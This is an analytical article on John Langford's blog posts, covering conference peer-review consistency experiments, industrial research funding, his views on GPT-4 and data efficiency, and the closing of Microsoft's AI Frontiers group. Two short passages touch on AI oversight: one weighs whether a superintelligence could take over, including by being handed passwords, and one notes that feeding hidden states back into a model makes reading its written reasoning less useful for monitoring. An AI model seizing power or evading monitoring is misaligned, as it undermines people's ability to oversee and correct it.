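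Better evidence came later from an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Reviewers who could see the names were more favorable to famous authors, with odds of recommending acceptance 1.76 times as high, and to top institutions, with odds 1.67 times as high. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports that WSDM switched to double-blind review as a result. But Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which hiding names reduced prestige bias less than one would hope and made reviewers disagree more. More disagreement is not necessarily bad, because reviewers who see a famous name may agree because of the name.

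Double-blind review was standard at machine learning conferences by 2013 and still was at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR in 2025. The blog defended the practice but did not introduce it. Langford doubted that it improved the quality of reviews much in the short term, and thought its long-term value lay in the public commitment to fairness.

### Reviewing the same papers twice

Until 2014 most of this argument rested on anecdotes. That year Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of NIPS, sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed both reviews:

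| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9 percent. Before the results came in, Cortes had predicted 25 percent and Lawrence 20.

Most submissions get rejected, so two committees will agree on many papers however they choose. Eric Price made this point in *the nips experiment* (2014), a blog post that set off much of the public reaction. According to *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (2014), he argued for measuring instead the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other would have rejected.

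Langford called this measure "arbitrariness" in *The NIPS experiment*. He put it at about 60 percent, compared with about 78 percent for a lottery, and concluded that the result of the process was "mostly arbitrary".

His figure was probably too high. He seems to have halved the 26 percent disagreement to get 13 percent, the share of papers that a given committee accepted and the other rejected, and then divided by the conference's overall acceptance rate of 22 percent. But the committees accepted about 26 percent of the papers in the experiment, and dividing by that gives about 49 percent. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would give 74 percent, so reviewing was somewhat further from a lottery than he suggested. The sample was small, however, and Cortes and Lawrence's own analysis gives a range of 36 to 62 percent.

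Langford did not think conferences should aim to eliminate arbitrariness from their decisions entirely. A conference could do that by accepting every paper whose file has a certain digital fingerprint, but its decisions would be useless. He also warned that accepting fewer papers would almost certainly make decisions more arbitrary, and he advised new authors not to be too discouraged by rejection.

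The post got three replies on hunch.net and none when Communications of the ACM republished it. One reader objected that things were not so bad, because a rejected paper had only about a one in six chance of acceptance on a second try. The number is right, but random selection would accept only about one in four of the rejected papers, so a first rejection is weaker evidence about a paper than the reader implied.

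Cortes and Lawrence later looked for the cause in about 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once they removed harshness, half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers did not share. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper, that much personal opinion made two committees disagree about 37 percent of the accepted papers.

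They also checked whether review scores predicted later citations. Among 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation. Among the rejected papers they could trace, papers with higher scores tended to have more citations. As far as citations measure a paper's worth, these results roughly match Langford's earlier speculation that reviewing might be useful mainly for weeding out the worst papers.

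NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. Arbitrariness was 50.6 percent, almost the same as in 2014, so growth had not made the decisions noticeably noisier. Langford was also right about selectivity. If the conference had accepted only the papers chosen as highlights, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with three in common.

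Organizers and area chairs later saw the other committee's reviews for papers on which the two had disagreed. They called the paper borderline in 48 percent of their answers, stood by their own decision in 45 percent, and agreed that the other committee had been right in 7 percent. One weakness of the experiment is that some authors put more work into answering whichever set of reviews looked more promising.

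Few conferences can review papers twice, but researchers are finding other ways to measure the noise. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates it from ordinary reviews at ICLR, and its simulation with three reviewers per paper matches the 2021 result. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) splits the 2,319 reviews of 298 of the 2021 papers into individual criticisms to compare what the two committees noticed.

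### The ICML 2020 experiments

During Langford's presidency, ICML ran experiments on its peer review process. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, which appeared on hunch.net and Carnegie Mellon's machine learning blog, describes three of them. It credits the work to Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah, Aarti Singh, Hal Daumé (a program chair that year) and Charvi Rastogi.

The first tested whether reviewers would be prejudiced by knowing that another conference had rejected a paper. Some conferences had started asking authors to declare such rejections, partly to discourage them from resubmitting the same work unchanged. Stelmakh and colleagues recruited students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading US universities, to try out as ICML reviewers, without telling them that the tryout was also an experiment. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers, and a random group learned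 beforehand that a similar conference had rejected the paper they were assigned.

The paper counts 133 reviewers and the blog post 134. Reviewers who knew of an earlier rejection scored the submission 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They marked it down most on technical quality. No real ICML decision depended on these scores, and experienced reviewers might behave differently. But about 35 percent of ICML's reviewers that year were fairly junior, and every submission had at least one of them. A single rejection is weak evidence about a paper's quality, so a penalty for having one is hard to defend. The experimenters suggested telling reviewers about earlier rejections only after they had submitted their first reviews.

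The finding also complicates a proposal that several people made in the 2013 thread on double-blind review, that conferences publish their reviews. One commenter in favor said that students could learn from the reviews and that reviewers might take more care. ICLR has published reviews of both rejected and accepted papers since 2017, so a later reviewer can look up a paper's history. Public reviews are now common enough that *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) could use reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025, including ICML and NeurIPS. Publishing reviewers' names has not caught on. The same commenter had warned that it would make a student hesitate to criticize a lab where they hoped to work.

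The second experiment tested whether the first person to speak sways a discussion. In a 2005 reply, someone who was evidently Langford worried that the loudest reviewer tends to win, which turns three reviewers into one. For about 1,500 real submissions, the experimenters asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to begin. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. This suggests that speaking order matters little, but a loud or famous reviewer could still dominate after speaking second.

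In the third experiment, ICML invited the 52 best reviewers from the tryout to review real submissions and assigned each a senior researcher for advice. Area chairs said that 30 percent of the newcomers' reviews exceeded expectations, compared with 14 percent of those by regular reviewers. Because the newcomers were both selected and mentored, the experiment can't separate the effects of selection and mentoring.

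## Posts on AI and industrial research, to November 2026

Langford wrote about research funding long before he wrote much about AI. In *Funding Research*, an early 2005 post, he gave two reasons why companies struggle to justify basic research. It is risky, because most projects fail and a few big successes have to pay for the rest. It also often produces only information, such as a better way to think about a problem, and information is hard to sell. Patents can help, but Langford thought they were clumsy and often useless. He concluded that countries tend to spend too little on research, and that governments have more reason to fund it than companies do.

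Langford's main examples were American. The old telephone monopoly had employed thousands of people at Bell Labs, who invented the transistor, the laser and Unix. Funding research let the monopoly put money out of regulators' reach and might bring some return. Once the monopoly broke up, that reason disappeared and the labs shrank drastically. Xerox PARC had shrunk too, and IBM and HP were moving toward work with quicker payoffs. He called Microsoft the "new monopoly on the block" and noted that it funded some basic research.

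The loss Langford described in most detail was that of the machine learning group AT&T had inherited from Bell Labs. He listed 12 members, including Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Vladimir Vapnik, who had few duties besides research. By 2005 they had scattered. He doubted that a random group of academics of the same size had influenced the field as much. The comparison favors AT&T, which had picked its people. But his main point was that the group had more time for research than professors, who also have to teach and run a university.

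In 2012 Yahoo!, Langford's employer, laid people off. In a post that Communications of the ACM carried, he wrote that this round, unlike earlier ones, was serious for the research lab. He moved to Microsoft that May. He wrote about employers' conduct again in *What is the Right Response to Employer Misconduct in Research?* (2020), after Google and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru parted ways in a dispute over a paper.

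### AlphaGo and GPT-4

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In *AlphaGo Is Not the Solution to AI*, which Communications of the ACM also published, Langford admired the result but complained of "giddy overstatement" about it. One of AlphaGo's main tools, a search that judges positions partly by playing games out from them, was already known to work unusually well in Go, so he was not sure the method would carry over to other board games. He also pointed to DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, which did badly on about a quarter of them. He suspected it explored too locally, trying small random variations on what it already did.

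Local exploration works poorly in a game that gives no reward until the player has made 20 correct two-way choices in a row. A program that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. Methods that explore systematically need far fewer attempts, but the ones with guarantees worked only on problems small enough to list every situation in a table.

DeepMind settled the doubt about board games the next year, when AlphaZero mastered chess and shogi with a similar method. The point about exploration was still relevant in 2020, when a DeepMind program first beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, partly through better exploration.

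GPT-4 surprised Langford much more. In *An AI Miracle Malcontent* (2023), he wrote that he had thought of language models as "really good autocomplete" and now saw a fair range of reasoning. He was unhappy with treating this as a miracle, because a miracle gives no basis for predicting what comes next. So he tried to explain it with three ingredients: training to predict the next word in a vast amount of internet text, a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) large enough to absorb it, and a little reinforcement learning so that the model could hold a conversation.

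The third struck him most. He read OpenAI's InstructGPT paper as showing that a small amount of reinforcement learning improved responses by two to three orders of magnitude. More exactly, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Langford called the result the "ghost of the internet". He considered it good at medicine, which people discuss a lot online, but sketchy on fan designs for the game Battletech, and he did not trust it with math. His judgment about math was soon out of date. By 2026 even research models with one billion parameters could solve about 70 percent of a standard set of grade-school word problems, and the leading models did far better. He also expected that mastering memory, skill formation and decision-making would take substantial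 changes to the core algorithms.

Langford was skeptical that AI would kill everyone within the next several years. He found it credible that drones would make war far more lethal in the medium term, and he thought AI might do almost all present-day jobs in a decade or two, a change for which society was unprepared. He doubted that a superintelligence could suddenly take over the world, since it might be unable to break encryption. He thought the thing to watch for was power concentrated without oversight, and he suggested starting from the ways societies already restrain large organizations. The encryption argument is the weakest of these, because an AI system doesn't need to break encryption if people have given it the password.

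He also worried that AI-generated text and video would make it harder for people to agree on what is real, and wanted society to defend objective reality in several ways. He was blunter in a line that Communications of the ACM displays: "Given a choice between the right to mass-disinform and democracy, I choose democracy."

### Headroom

In *Headroom for AI development* (2025), written with help from Dylan Foster and Alex Lamb, Langford argues that AI can get much better because animals and people already do things that current methods can't do as efficiently. His main example is language. Someone reading 300 words a minute takes in about 6.5 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), and speech runs at about half that. (Langford wrote 300 words a second, evidently a slip.) Allowing for sleep and silence, he estimates an average of one token a second. At that rate, a person needs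 almost 32 years to take in a billion tokens. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on about 10 trillion, or 10,000 times as many.

Langford answered four objections.

The first was that models might just need better text. He replied that Microsoft's Phi models were an attempt at this, and that the latest had still used 10 trillion tokens and was weaker than GPT-4 in most respects.

The second was that most of the learning might have happened through evolution. Humans and chimpanzees differ by about 35 million base pairs of DNA. If their lines split 10 million years ago and language began a million years ago, about a tenth of that difference arose since language began, and half of that tenth arose on the human side. That is 1.75 million base pairs, or 3.5 million bits, about 100,000 times fewer than the parameters in a large model. Counting every brain-related part of the genome gives only about 2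 billion bits.

The third objection was that people also learn from their other senses. Langford allowed a thousandfold increase for this, which gives a person a trillion tokens by age 31 and cuts the gap to a factor of ten.

The last was that the gap might not matter if more data can always make up for it. He accepted this as a business argument in some fields, but not where data are scarce, as with robots or when translating a new language.

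The answer about evolution shows that DNA can't store what a language model knows, but it doesn't rule out DNA storing a much better way of learning, which might take very few bits. This hardly weakens Langford's case, since he wanted researchers to look for a better way of learning. A bigger problem with the comparison is that GPT-4 learned dozens of languages along with law, medicine and programming, which no child does.

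The arithmetic still holds up. Leading AI companies seldom publish their token counts, but Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, and two 2026 papers give exact figures for small models. Langford co-wrote one of them, *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues). Researchers in Hong Kong and at Yale wrote the other, *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues).

| Learner | Tokens | Compared with a person's language |
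|---|---|---|
| Person aged about 31, language only | 1 billion | 1 |
| Xiong and colleagues' largest model | 128 billion | 128 |
| Wang and colleagues' largest full-bandwidth model | 400 billion | 400 |
| Wang and colleagues' largest standard model | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
| Person aged about 31, with a generous allowance for other senses | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
| GPT-4, reportedly | 10 trillion | 10,000 |
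| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 36,000 |

So the gap was, if anything, wider after GPT-4. (Langford's 2023 guess that such models were trained on a million lifetimes' worth of text was too high. By his later figures, GPT-4 was trained on about 4,000 lifetimes' worth, at 80 years each.) But he had also warned that good text was running out and that the largest models might need to learn more efficiently to keep improving. They have improved enormously since, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from using text better.

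Two shorter examples concern size and memory. The Portia spider, with a brain a millionth the size of a human's, can plan and carry out a hunt that lasts up to an hour. Langford estimated that its brain is equivalent to a model of about 100 million numbers, and asked whether anyone could build a model that small that gets around in the real world. A squirrel finds its nuts months after burying them. If it takes in one picture a second for 12 hours a day, at a thousand tokens a picture, it goes through nearly 4 billion tokens in three months. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 could take in about a million tokens at once.

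### The end of AI Frontiers

Langford announced his departure in *The End of AI Frontiers* on November 6, 2026. The post before it was *Curbing AI with Flight Recorders, Brainwash Entrapment Tests, and 3rd Party Evaluation*.

Langford traced the AI Frontiers group at Microsoft Research to the release of ChatGPT. By 2023 other labs were putting so many people and so much computing power into their projects that a Microsoft researcher with a clever idea would probably finish late and convince nobody. One person couldn't build strong enough versions of existing models to compare the idea with. Langford and several others therefore set up the group to pursue larger, coordinated projects. It had about 50 people and was often badly short of computing power.

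Much of the group's work was on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks. It produced AutoGen, which coordinates several agents, and Fara, which operates a computer. In New York, Langford and a few colleagues worked on more basic changes to how models learn, including the full-bandwidth transformer. The group shared its code with the rest of Microsoft Research by default. Langford knew of at least four separate efforts there to build software for creating models, and the three outside the group were not in repositories open to everyone in the organization.

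In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division. Langford could see the sense in combining them, and each side was ahead in some areas. He blamed the failure on the division's leaders, who had come from Inflection. Microsoft had hired two of that startup's three founders and most of its staff in 2024. "The core philosophy there is scaling, and aggressively not research," he wrote. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. The main job in such a division is getting and cleaning data, which was far from his group's work. He also thought there was plenty of evidence that the division did not want his group.

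He conceded that bigger models make better predictions and that the returns to scale are "far more predictable than returns to research". He had made a similar argument in 2005, when he described research as a gamble with rare payoffs. But he called giving up on research altogether shortsighted and "not fun".

So he found places for his staff as best he could, and left. He believed that every other founding member of the group's leadership had reached a similar conclusion. He talked to people at Microsoft Research about going back but decided against it. He had not been able to get his innovations used, or even seriously considered, inside Microsoft AI, and expected to do worse from outside. He also feared that Microsoft Research no longer kept to its basic deal, "do good work and good things happen", because the company had moved his group without its consent even though, as he saw it, the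 group had done good work.

Microsoft's account differs from Langford's but doesn't directly contradict it. Microsoft says on the lab's web page that AI Frontiers joined Microsoft AI and would continue its research on agents and models there, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). The page lists Ece Kamar as the lab's director. But Microsoft last updated it on September 14, almost eight weeks before Langford's post, so it describes a plan and doesn't cover the later events he complained about. EconoTimes also points out that Langford didn't make clear whether he meant that the whole lab was over or only the group he had helped found.

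### What the research was worth

Langford's evidence for returns to research was the full-bandwidth transformer. An ordinary language model writes one token at a time. It picks each token using a long list of numbers computed in its top layer, but only the token goes back in at the bottom. In Wang and colleagues' models, the list has 1,536 numbers, while a token from their vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. Results from the lower layers stay in memory, but only the layers above them can use them. The full-bandwidth transformer feeds the top layer's list back in along with the token, which adds less than 1 percent to the computation for each token.

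Training is harder, because models normally train on all the tokens of a text at once, which doesn't work if each step needs the result of the one before. Wang and colleagues run the model over the text two or three times, feeding in the results of the previous pass. To save compute, they do this only late in training, with two passes for 22 percent of the batches and three for 3 percent. Training then takes 0.75 + 2 × 0.22 + 3 × 0.03, or 1.28 times the compute of ordinary training. Without the three-pass batches, the model became unstable when the feedback went on for long.

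After further training to follow instructions, the models had these scores (percent) on two sets of math problems and two of programming problems:

| Test | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Same model, reading the question twice | Standard, 400 billion | Standard, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 71.0 | 71.8 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (math) | 45.4 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 47.2 | 47.6 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
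| MBPP (programming) | 40.6 | 41.7 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that their models match or nearly match standard ones trained on about 50 percent more tokens. This is useful when text is scarce, but the saving in computing power is smaller, about 15 percent, because their models take 1.28 times as much computation to train on the same number of tokens.

In his post, Langford suggested that the benefit could be much larger. He cited ByteDance's experiments on a variant called Recycler, which he said might make a model comparable to one twice its size, and asked what halving the cost of training and running models would be worth when the industry's investments were approaching a trillion dollars.

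An outside test by Xiong and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained their own version of the full-bandwidth transformer, with 1.6 billion parameters, and found that it improved on an ordinary model only as much as training on 1.18 times the tokens would. It ran two passes in the last quarter of training, which takes about 1.25 times the compute, so an ordinary model trained for 25 percent longer would have done slightly better. Feeding the list back in the way Recycler does worked better. Its gain, interpolated from their results, was equivalent to roughly 1.3 times the tokens, still well short of halving the tokens needed. The test isn't decisive, because Xiong and colleagues were promoting a rival design, used a different type of transformer and left out part of the original recipe.

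Their own design, in which every layer can read the higher layers' results from the previous token, worked as well as training a standard model on 1.38 times as many tokens, a gain of about 10 percent in computing power for a model of fixed size. But they found that using the extra computing power for a larger model works about as well, if a company is free to build one and has enough text to train it. This is close to the argument for scaling that Langford opposed. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) report somewhat better results with a related idea in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. Their models beat standard ones trained on the same number of tokens, and matched or beat them with the same computing power.

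None of these models has more than 4 billion parameters, so the methods' savings on a leading model are unknown. But research can pay for itself without halving costs. If a company spends $10 billion on training, a 10 percent gain in efficiency saves about $900 million, or $18 million for each member of a group of 50. Langford is therefore much more likely to be right that the research pays off than about how much it returns.

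His post omits a drawback that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can watch for bad behavior in AI models by reading the reasoning the models write down, and the method makes this harder because more of the computation never appears in words.

### The response

The press coverage was modest and relied heavily on Langford's post. Amin (2026), in the Egyptian newspaper *Youm7*, called Langford's departure a blow to AI research. Dobler (2026), in *Microsofts KI-Labor AI Frontiers endet laut Mitgründer Langford*, attributed the news of the lab's end to Langford and considered what it meant for companies that build on AutoGen. O'Shei (2026), in *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research*, stated as fact that Microsoft had dissolved the group. He found the preference for scaling commercially understandable but "an expensive blind spot". He also wrote that better designs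 can halve costs, although Langford had written only that they "might".

There was hardly any discussion on hunch.net itself. The only comment in the first day or so was about a dead link elsewhere on the site. The blog's list of its five latest comments at that point included comments on posts from as far back as 2021. The only real exchange on the list was between Langford and Nikos Karampatziakis, another machine learning researcher, under *An AI Miracle Malcontent*. The list included no comments on *Headroom for AI development*.

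Langford did not name a new employer in his post, and EconoTimes named none on November 15.
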